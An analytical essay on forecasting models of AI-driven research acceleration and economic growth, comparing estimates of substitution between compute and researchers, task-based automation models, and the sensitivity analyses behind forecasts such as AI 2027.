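AI companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set K to a third of T for every company in every year. The number of experiments, E, is the input whose effect they wanted to measure, but this assumption makes it x/3 in every firm-year, so it varies only when x does. They acknowledge in a footnote that the frontier-experiments estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

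The problem looks worse than the footnote suggests. Because K is always T/3, controlling for training compute also controls for research compute, leaving only the number of staff for the regression to explain. The −0.10 estimate therefore measures how staff numbers varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute, and provides no independent information about experiments. The regression explains 98% of the variation, which isn't surprising because research compute is effectively on both sides of the equation.

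This also weakens an argument against the raw-compute estimate. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't change σ. But their training compute is their research compute multiplied by three, so any error in research compute is on both sides of the equation and could change the estimate of σ even if raw compute were the right input.

The one-third figure may be far off. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. That puts the ratio of experiment to training compute at nine to one, which is 27 times the ratio of one to three, although the two sources may define training differently. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor in every year, neither estimate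 of σ would change, but a ratio that rose or fell as companies grew could bias both.

The other variables involve a lot of guesswork too. The staff counts include operations and product staff. Reliable wage data come from financial statements, which cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018. The other wages are estimates from sources such as job postings and salary websites, and the chips each company used are also guesses. Even with perfect data, 27 observations from four companies would be very few. Causation could also run the other way if researchers who get better at using compute earn higher wages. An attempt to correct for this with local wage levels gave similar results, 2.77 and 0.13.

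Most of the other checks also preserved the contrast. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave σ estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. Starting the sample in 2020 left 16 firm-years and lowered the raw-compute estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the recent data are also compatible with a σ below 1.

In one check, the raw-compute estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). The check adjusted for algorithmic improvements, which let the same chips run more experiments of a given kind and so make the effective price of research compute fall faster than the rental price of chips. Although Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, by their own conditions an explosion is possible with a σ of 2.58 but not with a σ of 0.89. Even so, 0.89 is close enough to 1 that a 1,000-fold gain might arrive only slightly later.

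So the study provides little evidence for any particular σ, and better evidence that a forecaster could get almost any answer by choosing what counts as an input. Whitfill and Wu report both specifications and say it isn't obvious which is correct.

### Models that assume an answer

Other models assume an answer instead of estimating it from data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only research input, on the grounds that this is plausible and simplifies the relationship between compute growth and time horizons. In such a model, adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would not speed up research.

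*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* assumes a σ of 1 between compute and scientists, which implies substantial substitution, and then tests that assumption. Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute. He notes that it could be a strong complement to research labour, so the half of his simulated cases that explode are ones in which experiments are never scarce. All three papers state their choices openly, and none is unreasonable. But a reader who compares the forecasts without also comparing the research inputs could mistake a disagreement about equations for a disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

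### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck objection

Because there is so little data on AI companies, sceptics of a software explosion have borrowed σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If F is the speed of software progress and the weights are equal, a σ of 0.7 limits that speed to about five times today's, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are.

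Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a range of economic estimates that corresponds to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. These values imply speed limits on AI progress of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson offers several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

One objection to using the manufacturing figure is that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection, but it is an equally good reason to doubt a high σ. Davidson adds that economists usually find a higher σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever input has become abundant. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks, though that seems optimistic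 if they have to run experiments to find out which new methods work.

The estimates also count workers without adjusting for skill. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. An AI workforce could become both larger and more capable, and a CES function that measures L by headcount leaves out the gain in capability.

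Davidson also works backwards from the speed limit to σ. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, he finds a limit below ten times today's speed implausible. A limit of at least ten times requires a σ of at least 0.77 with equal weights, or at least 0.85 with the two-thirds weight on compute that Ho and Whitfill use. This is a reasonable way to choose a parameter without good data, but it means an intuition about the forecast determines the equation that produces the forecast.

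His best guess is a σ between about 0.83 and 1. He considers the difference within this range small until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but with only 1,000 times as much labour, his formula already gives 10 times the starting speed at the bottom of the range and 32 times at the top. With 100,000 times as much labour, it gives 20 times and 316 times. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware, at 10–40%.

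### How large experiments have to be

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and more efficient algorithms let researchers run more of them on a fixed stock of chips. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both AI labour and the number of experiments, research effort also doubles, whatever σ is, because a CES function doubles when both of its inputs do. An explosion then requires only that λ exceed β, so the dispute about σ is irrelevant under this form.

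A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the frontier matter. Better algorithms make these experiments more productive, but they do the same for the largest training runs, so the ratio of research compute to training compute doesn't change. On this view, the number of near-frontier experiments is fixed.

Davidson doubts this for two reasons. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If experiments and researchers were perfect complements, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. The second is a good argument against a σ near zero, but it depends on the number of experiments the whole world can run. Leading companies may have kept their own number steady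 by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips.

The evidence on extrapolation is less favourable to him. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran some small-scale tests. It found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. But researchers made those advances while compute was growing quickly and they had little reason to limit how much they used. With fixed hardware and far more labour, they might find different kinds of improvement.

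Fixed hardware could also limit the benefit of algorithms after someone has found them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The usual equation for AI capability is C = A · T, where T is training compute, so a 1,000-fold better algorithm is worth as much as 1,000 times more compute. They compare it with

C = min(A, T) · T

in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If A is a tenth of T today, all future algorithms together can improve capability at most tenfold until companies get more training compute. Substitution between researchers and experiments makes no difference to that limit. They present it as an extreme, but they consider the usual equation conclusively refuted by the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, in which most of the efficiency gains depended on scale.

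### Experiments that could measure substitution

Ho and Whitfill concluded that models and historical data could add little more to the debate and that it needed experiments, though they didn't expect these to settle everything. They suggested assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much each group discovers. They also wanted to test how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Both experiments would address the dispute more directly than company accounts do, but checking the result at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

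A year later, no one had a better estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They ask how much a small improvement in AI capability currently raises research effort, instead of choosing a function for combining people, AI and compute.

One rough calibration measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In this calibration, software progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%.

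The actual gain per point appears to be below 15%. Even the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff survey, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate, comes to only about 9% a point spread over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. They think the gain per point is increasing and don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

This calculation can do without σ only for the present. If the gain per point passed 15%, progress would start to accelerate, but σ would determine how quickly a shortage of experiments reduced the gain again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore still want to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other. They propose giving teams random amounts of each, or using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,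 twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be useful for estimating the weights, but probably not σ. With equal weights and λ at 1, doubling the researchers raises progress by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2. Managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish these. A tenfold increase in AI labour would multiply progress by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 for the same values of σ, and an experiment has a much better chance of detecting those differences.

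## Human and AI labour in models of the whole economy

The dispute over compute and researchers also arises for the whole economy, where the question is how much the remaining human work limits output when AI does ordinary work. In growth models, economists usually either count AI systems as extra workers who replace people one for one, or assign some tasks to AI and combine the results with people's work through a CES function.

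### AI as extra workers

JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the Joint Vienna Institute, gives the one-for-one equation as

Y = A · F(K, L + M)

Here Y is the economy's output, A is its technology, K is its capital and L is its human workers. M is the number of AI workers, measured by how many people they could replace.

Suppose F is a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of two-thirds on labour, and companies build nine AI workers for every person. The workforce is now ten times as large. If capital stays the same, output rises 4.6-fold and wages fall by 54%, because each worker has a tenth as much capital to work with. If capital also grows tenfold, output rises tenfold and wages return to their starting level. Adding AI workers never raises wages in this equation, because no firm would pay a person more than it costs to run an AI that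 does the same job.

Output has no ceiling, though. Companies can keep building both capital and AI workers, so the number of human workers stops mattering and output becomes proportional to capital. The economy then grows exponentially at a rate that depends on how much people invest. For growth to keep accelerating, technology has to improve as well.

### AI as a performer of tasks

A task-based model divides all work into many small tasks. People can do any of them, and AI can do a share α. If y(i) is the amount of task i that people and AI complete, output is

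Y = (∫ y(i)^((σ − 1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity σ now measures how easily one task substitutes for another, and most of these models set it below 1. Within an automated task, AI usually still replaces people one for one, so a task-based model becomes a one-for-one model when α reaches 1.

Suppose AI can do its share of the tasks in unlimited quantities. With σ below 1, those tasks then stop limiting output and drop out of the equation. People move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − α) times as much labour as before. Output therefore can't exceed

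L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli proves this for AI research. The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the same expression, multiplied by the level of technology, for the highest wage that an economy can pay. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what people would produce with no automation:

| Share automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
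| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Most of the potential gain comes from the last few percent of tasks. At a σ of 0.5, automating the first 90% of tasks raises the ceiling on output 100-fold, and automating the next 9% raises it another 100-fold.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers can do any remaining task. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of AI automation, makes the same assumption by default but includes an option for the opposite extreme, in which each person can do only one task and stops working once AI automates it. The exponent then becomes −σ/(1 − σ). With 90% of tasks automated and a σ of 0.5, the ceiling falls from 100 to 10.

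If automation stops for good at some share below 100%, output stays below a fixed ceiling unless people get better at the remaining tasks. If it reaches 100%, there is no ceiling. If it approaches 100% without ever getting there, the ceiling keeps rising, and the result depends on how fast it rises. Tadepalli's model works this way, so progress can explode even though AI never automates all of AI research.

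Wages behave differently from output. When output is at its ceiling, AI's work is so abundant that its price is zero, and all income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. Their wage therefore rises without limit as automation approaches 100%, but at exactly 100% it drops to the one-for-one level.

### How many hard tasks there are

Whether AI eventually automates every task depends on the tail of the distribution of task complexity, meaning how many tasks are extremely hard for AI. Korinek and Suh measure complexity by the computation a machine needs to do a task. They assume that the maximum complexity AI can handle grows exponentially, then compare distributions with different tails.

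Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario uses a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. AI automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had used a similar rule in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). The main result of that paper is a condition for explosive growth. As Tadepalli notes, Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasise that such growth requires full automation. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, AI automates 1% of the remaining tasks a year, σ is 0.5, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year.

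The Pareto tail makes it possible for wages to keep rising, but the 2% growth rate depends on the parameters. When capital is plentiful, wages grow at the same rate as the ceiling, which is the 1% automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With a σ of 0.3, wages would grow at about 1.4%.

The paper's other main scenarios assume that there is a hardest task, because the human brain has limited computing capacity. AI automates every task within 20 years in one scenario and within five in the other, the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth eventually settles at 18% a year in both. Wages collapse before automation is complete and then stop growing. With the paper's parameters, they end up about 64% below where they started.

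The collapse in wages follows from the equations, since full automation turns the model into a one-for-one model, but the 18% growth rate depends on the parameters. Once capital can do everything, a unit of it produces half a unit of output a year. Subtracting 10% for depreciation and 4% for people's impatience leaves 36%, and dividing by 2, for their reluctance to postpone consumption, gives 18%. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output instead, growth would be 8%. Neither σ nor the date of full automation affects the growth rate.

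Wages collapse early because automated tasks need capital. People earn more than the one-for-one wage only while the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L). Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so without further investment the collapse would come at 82% automation. Preventing the collapse at 99% automation would take 99 units of capital per worker.

An endless supply of hard tasks therefore doesn't protect wages if automation is too fast. With Korinek and Suh's parameters and a Pareto tail, long-run wage growth rises with the speed of automation until AI is taking over 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Beyond that rate wage growth slows, and above 18% a year wages collapse, because investment can't keep up. In the abstract of the NBER version, Korinek and Suh make slow automation the condition for wages to rise forever. A temporary burst of automation does less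 lasting harm. In a scenario where AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail, wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine, once the economy has built up enough capital.

Korinek and Suh reverse the business-as-usual result by adding an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, and giving it 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years. After 25 years, workers earn no more than the capital that could replace them, even though there are always hard tasks left to automate. The fixed input limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation eventually outpaces the growth of capital. Forecasts of permanently rising wages therefore depend on assumptions about natural resources as well as AI.

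Tadepalli tried to measure the tail for AI research. He used the time people take on a task as a measure of its difficulty and fitted a Pareto tail to the completion times of 96 METR tasks. His central estimate implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, with a range of about 30% to 73%. If horizons double every 131 days, the share of work left to humans shrinks by about 92% a year. If the whole economy were automated at that speed, Korinek and Suh's equations would imply that wages collapse despite the Pareto tail. But METR chose its tasks to test AI models, mostly on software, so they are a poor guide to how many hard tasks there are in nursing or construction.

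GATE assumes a bounded tail, with the automated share rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. Korinek and Suh use the same shape in their full-automation scenarios. Users can change how much compute full automation takes, but not the assumption that enough compute would achieve it. In an optional setting, investors doubt that automation will be complete, but full automation remains the true outcome. Epoch AI says it assumes full automation because it is mainly interested in the economic effects of the transition to artificial general intelligence.

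GATE also requires σ to be below 1, and Tadepalli gives its value as 0.61. Tasks that only humans can do can therefore slow growth until AI can do all of them. Investment can then produce labour as well as capital, and the model approaches the one-for-one case. GATE is interactive, so its growth rates depend on the user's settings. Its equations guarantee only that human work eventually stops being a bottleneck if compute grows enough.

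### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put much more emphasis on bottlenecks. They set σ at 0.3 and call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits output. In their model, machines keep improving at the tasks they already do, whereas the 2019 model of Aghion and his co-authors held machines' productivity at a given task constant. Firms automate another task once a machine can do it more cheaply.

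They first calculate how much GDP would rise if part of the economy became infinitely productive. If that part receives a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software receives about 2% of GDP, so even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% at a σ of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by less than 20% at a σ of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and more than 200% at 0.75. These figures are low partly because the calculation assumes that displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks, which is reasonable for the first few years but less so for a long-run forecast.

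In their full model, automation speeds up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They run it with two sets of parameters. One matches the US private business sector since 1950, where machines' productivity at their tasks grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The other matches the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points, and they apply that gap to the whole economy.

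| Parameters | Growth at the start | Later growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private business | 2% a year | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Computer industry | 4.2% a year | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

With the private-business parameters, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. With the computer-industry parameters, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The version with computer-industry parameters starts with growth at about twice its normal rate, so it describes a sudden break with the past.

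Jones and Tonetti vary the limit on automation separately. Firms either eventually automate every task, approach 100% without reaching it, or always need people for 3% of tasks. In the long run, growth explodes with full automation, but with a permanent 3% it eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5% a year. With the private-business parameters, however, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A forecast for 2040 depends far more on how fast machines improve than on whether the last 3% of tasks can ever be automated.

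The value of σ also matters more than the slow growth in the table suggests. If automation approaches 100% without reaching it, growth explodes when the strength of the feedback is above 1. Jones and Tonetti approximate that strength as

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5% is people's own improvement and 3% is the economy's total growth. For private business x is 1.7%, which gives 0.98 with their σ of 0.3. With Korinek and Suh's σ of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, it gives 1.3. The private-business economy would then also explode eventually, although its equations are the same.

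### Adding up savings task by task

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives a much lower estimate, which Jones and Tonetti report as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade. Acemoglu uses a first-order approximation that multiplies each task's share of the economy by the proportion of its cost that AI saves, then adds up the results. For example, if AI cuts costs by 15% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year over ten years.

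For savings this small, the method has the advantage of needing no estimate of σ. In the same example, a CES function with a σ of 0.5 gives almost the same answer, 0.79%. But the approximation fails for large changes. If AI cut costs by 99% in tasks that make up 90% of the economy, adding up the savings would give a gain of 89%, whereas the CES function would give a 28-fold increase in output. Adding up the savings would give a gain of only 100% even if AI made every task free.

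The equation also can't produce accelerating growth, whatever numbers go into it. It treats AI as a set of one-off savings, which don't fund more investment or speed up the research that would lead to further savings. The size of the estimate depends on how many tasks AI affects within ten years and how much it saves on each. Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of those choices in 2024 and, according to Jones and Tonetti, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu's method is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of modest AI over a decade, but its result isn't evidence against explosive growth, because the equation rules that out.

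### What past automation can show

Jones and Tonetti have the most historical evidence for their choices. For σ, they cite a meta-analysis that argues for a mean of 0.3, along with recent estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These studies measure substitution between capital and labour, which includes firms' ability to automate more tasks. Substitution between the tasks themselves should be harder, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

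Computers illustrate this more directly. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became cheaper. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%, as we would expect if σ were below 1.

The history of automation also suggests that bottlenecks matter. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, US businesses had automated 33% of their tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023, but growth didn't rise sharply. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but with less and less effect on total output.

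These figures depend on an uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades, a measurement they call "heroic". When they test an automation rate half as high as the measured one, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people in private business shrinks to 0.1 points. Their slower forecast depends on that gap, so an error in ChatGPT's judgements could change the forecast substantially.

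Their accounting also fits poorly with a higher σ. With σ at 0.5, it implies that a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated at least 134% of productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen even though machines kept improving. This is some evidence against the σ of 0.5 in Korinek and Suh's model and the 0.61 in GATE, but it could equally mean that ChatGPT overestimated how quickly firms automated.

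Advocates of full-automation models can accept this evidence and reply that it comes from economies in which people still did many of the tasks. The estimated human share fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, which is less than two halvings, but a forecast may need to cover a fall to 1% or zero. GATE's documentation argues that AI differs from earlier automation because it could eventually do every task people now do. In Korinek and Suh's equations, σ has no effect on output after full automation, because no human task remains as a bottleneck. Even a perfect estimate of σ from past data would then not help forecast growth in such an economy.

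This is a good reply about the long run, but we can't infer from the past that full automation will happen either. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that we can't necessarily infer what happens to the last tasks from parameters chosen to match history, so they try three possibilities. Historical estimates of σ are more useful for the transition. The lower σ is, the more tasks AI has to take over before growth speeds up noticeably. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of weak links have to be removed first, which delays the large gains.

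How long that delay lasts depends on the speed of automation. In the fastest scenario in one version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on that version, forecasts growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because its author expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

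## What sensitivity analyses vary and what they leave fixed

A *sensitivity analysis* measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change, which helps a forecaster find the assumptions that matter most. The simplest version changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their best estimates. A more thorough version draws random values for all the uncertain inputs and works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each. Both versions test only the inputs that the forecaster chooses to vary.

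### An input's share of the variance

Variance measures how spread out a set of results is. If a result is either yes or no, and the chance of yes is p, the variance is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, and zero when the answer is certain. An input's *first-order Sobol index* is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value and nothing else:

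S = 1 − (average variance once the input is known) / (variance now)

Suppose a model produces an explosion only if two independent conditions both hold, and each has a 50% chance. The chance of an explosion is 25%, so the variance is 0.1875. If we learn that one condition fails, there is no explosion and the variance is zero. If we learn that it holds, the chance of an explosion is 50% and the variance is 0.25. The average of these two variances is 0.125, a third lower than before, so each condition has an index of one third. The last third of the variance disappears only when we know the state of both conditions.

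An input that never varies has a sensitivity index of zero, even if changing it would greatly change the result. AI 2027's original model fixed d at 0.9 in every superexponential run, so d accounted for none of the variance within those runs, even though changing it can move a forecast by decades.

### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli used this method on his two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. Each condition is that a ratio must exceed 1:

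efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research staff

capability returns = k · s · (growth in time horizons) / ((1 − σ) · growth in research staff)

k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, s is the share of horizon growth that comes from software, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. He drew the six inputs independently, 200,000 times. The growth rates are in log units, so 0.92 means 2.5-fold growth per year.

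| Input | Best estimate | Range | Sobol index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency growth matters most because it is very uncertain and its best estimate gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth explode, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

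The six indices add up to only 61% because some of the variance depends on combinations of inputs. Learning the value of every input except efficiency growth would remove just 24% of the total variance.

The capability condition fails in about one draw in seven, but changing one input at a time would have missed some of the combinations that make it fail. With the other inputs at their best estimates, the condition holds for every value of k, s, σ and horizon growth in the table, so those four inputs would appear not to matter. If k is 0.7 and σ is 0.2, however, capability returns are only 0.90 and the condition fails.

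The 49% figure is a share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He thinks the data are too noisy, and too dependent on past AI development, to support a precise probability even if the model were literally true. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, because it doesn't depend on whether either ratio is above 1.

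His ranges reflect some choices of method as well as measurement error. The low value of k comes from fitting the tail to tasks longer than one hour, and the best estimate comes from fitting it to tasks longer than four hours. But he kept the Pareto shape of the tail in every draw.

The distribution for efficiency growth is narrower than the spread of the four estimates it pools, because its width is the average of their individual uncertainties and ignores the differences between them. One estimate is only 0.09, almost six standard deviations below the middle of the distribution, so values that low are practically never drawn. This matters little for the headline result. If each draw instead used one of the four estimates, chosen at random with the original weights, about 57% of draws would meet the efficiency condition instead of 56%.

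### Why σ appears to matter so little

The index of 2% is for a different σ from the one that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate, getting 2.58 and −0.10, so it doesn't show that the arguments about theirs were a waste of time. Tadepalli's σ describes how well AI labour, running on the compute used for finished models, can replace human researchers across research tasks, while Whitfill and Wu's describes how well researchers can replace the compute used for training and experiments. Tadepalli says no estimate of his σ exists. He took its central value and upper limit from GATE, and he treats Whitfill and Wu's results as indirect evidence.

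His σ enters only the capability condition, which is the tighter of the two in 20% of draws. A rough calculation from his published distributions suggests that about a third of draws explode if σ is 0, compared with 56% if it is 0.83. Across the whole range, σ typically shifts the share of draws that explode by about 7 percentage points. Because variance is calculated from the squares of such differences, σ accounts for only 2% of the total variance.

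The first-order index also leaves out most of the effect σ has in combination with other inputs. If someone knew the other five inputs exactly but not σ, roughly 15% of the original variance would remain.

The model requires σ to be below 1, and the analysis varies it only up to 0.83. Extending the range closer to 1 wouldn't give σ much more influence, because at 0.83 the capability condition already holds in practically every draw, and the share of draws that explode can't exceed the 56% that meet the efficiency condition.

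The much bigger restriction is that the model leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks to an explosion. The only number it affects is the upper limit for growth in research staff, which comes from a formula that counts experimental compute as two-thirds of research input. This makes past progress appear to have taken more research input, but a shortage of experiments still can't slow future progress in the model.

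The simulation doesn't include experiments or the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Whitfill and Wu's conditions suggest that adding them could change its result from 49% to zero, depending on the elasticity. If compute and researchers are substitutes, the result stays at 49%. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute has a two-thirds weight, returns have to exceed 3, which they do in fewer than 1% of the simulation's draws. If the elasticity is below 1, no draws explode, although an elasticity just below 1 could still allow a large burst of progress.

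A forecaster can include this kind of doubt by making the choice of equation another random input. Suppose half of the draws use Tadepalli's model and half use one in which experiments always prevent an explosion. The share of draws that end in an explosion falls to about 25%. The choice of model has an index of about 32%, and the index for efficiency growth falls from 45% to 15%. The even split is only an illustration, but it shows that efficiency growth ranks as the largest source of uncertainty partly because the bottleneck from experiments isn't among the inputs.

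### What eight forecasts varied

The table compares eight forecasting exercises. For AI 2027, it covers the original version of *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario in April 2025.

| Forecast | Numbers varied | Equations varied | Main choices left fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues | Tasks, runs, AI models, human times, fitting settings | None for the forecast date | Exponential trend |
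| Lifland and Jurkovic | Doubling time, horizon needed, cost and speed, lead of unreleased models | Three shapes of horizon growth | Starting horizon; 10% change per doubling |
| AI Futures Model | Visitors can change d and other settings | Revenue or coding uplift instead of time horizon, since August 2026 | One d for all future doublings |
| Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data | Difficulty, ability and trend, estimated together | Four trends | Human times treated as exact |
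| Whitfill and Wu | Years, companies, wages | Two measures of research compute | Research compute is a third of training compute |
| GATE | Users can change the parameters | Three main add-ons | Enough compute automates everything |
| Jones and Tonetti | Two sets of parameters; slower automation | Three limits on automation | Tasks combine through a CES function |
| Tadepalli | Six inputs | None | No experimental compute; Pareto tail |

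These eight forecasts are prominent in arguments about functional form and include enough detail about their methods for others to check, so they probably disclose more than most forecasts do. Because they aren't a random sample, we can't use them to estimate how common any of these practices is.

Six of the eight tried more than one equation, but usually for only one part of the model. Kwa and colleagues tried only one when they forecast the date of a one-month horizon. For each source of error, they made 10,000 random changes to the data and recalculated the date. The forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. In the caption, they warn that the interval omits future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply to real work, "which are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

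Another exponential fit, using only models from 2024 and 2025, put half the probability in 2027 or earlier. The choice of years therefore moved the date by about as much as the full width of the interval, although the shorter trend was based on only seven frontier models.

In GATE, users can change investors' expectations, how easily workers move between tasks, and whether research benefits spill over to others. Epoch AI also suggests changing the parameters slightly when a result looks strange, which is a way to catch numerical errors and doesn't measure uncertainty about the future. Epoch AI's *impact report 2025* lists calibration against real data and fine-tuning of the equations as further work, so GATE's outputs are better seen as scenarios than as predictions.

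### The effect of changing AI 2027's equations

Lifland published the effect of each revision he made to the AI 2027 model in May 2025, so changes to its equations can be compared directly with changes to its numbers. The model uses two methods. One extends the trend in time horizons, and the other estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. The table gives each revision's effect on the median date in months.

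| Revision | Time horizons | Benchmark and gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New equations for software progress | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth becomes likelier at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Software's starting share of progress becomes uncertain | +3 | +2 |
| That share rises from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of compute | 0 | +2 |
| d becomes uncertain | +1 | +1 |

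The new equations had the largest effect in both methods. They combine labour and compute into research effort and assume that each doubling of total effort produces the same amount of progress. Lifland cautions that the figures are accurate only to a month or two, because each comes from 5,000 simulations.

Making d uncertain moved the median by only a month, although titotal had strongly criticised the fixed value. The median is a poor test of this change because letting d be higher or lower than before makes early dates earlier and late dates later, and the middle may hardly move. The upper end of the time-horizon method's 80% interval went from 2039 to 2052, but the published figures don't show how much of this came from d.

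In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi partly defends the original design. He thinks the mix of exponential, superexponential and slower growth was meant to represent uncertainty in general, in place of a full distribution for every parameter. Lifland gave those three shapes weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The mix captures some structural uncertainty that a single trend would miss. But every superexponential run used the same d, and thezvi agrees with titotal that essentially all the parameters should have been uncertain.

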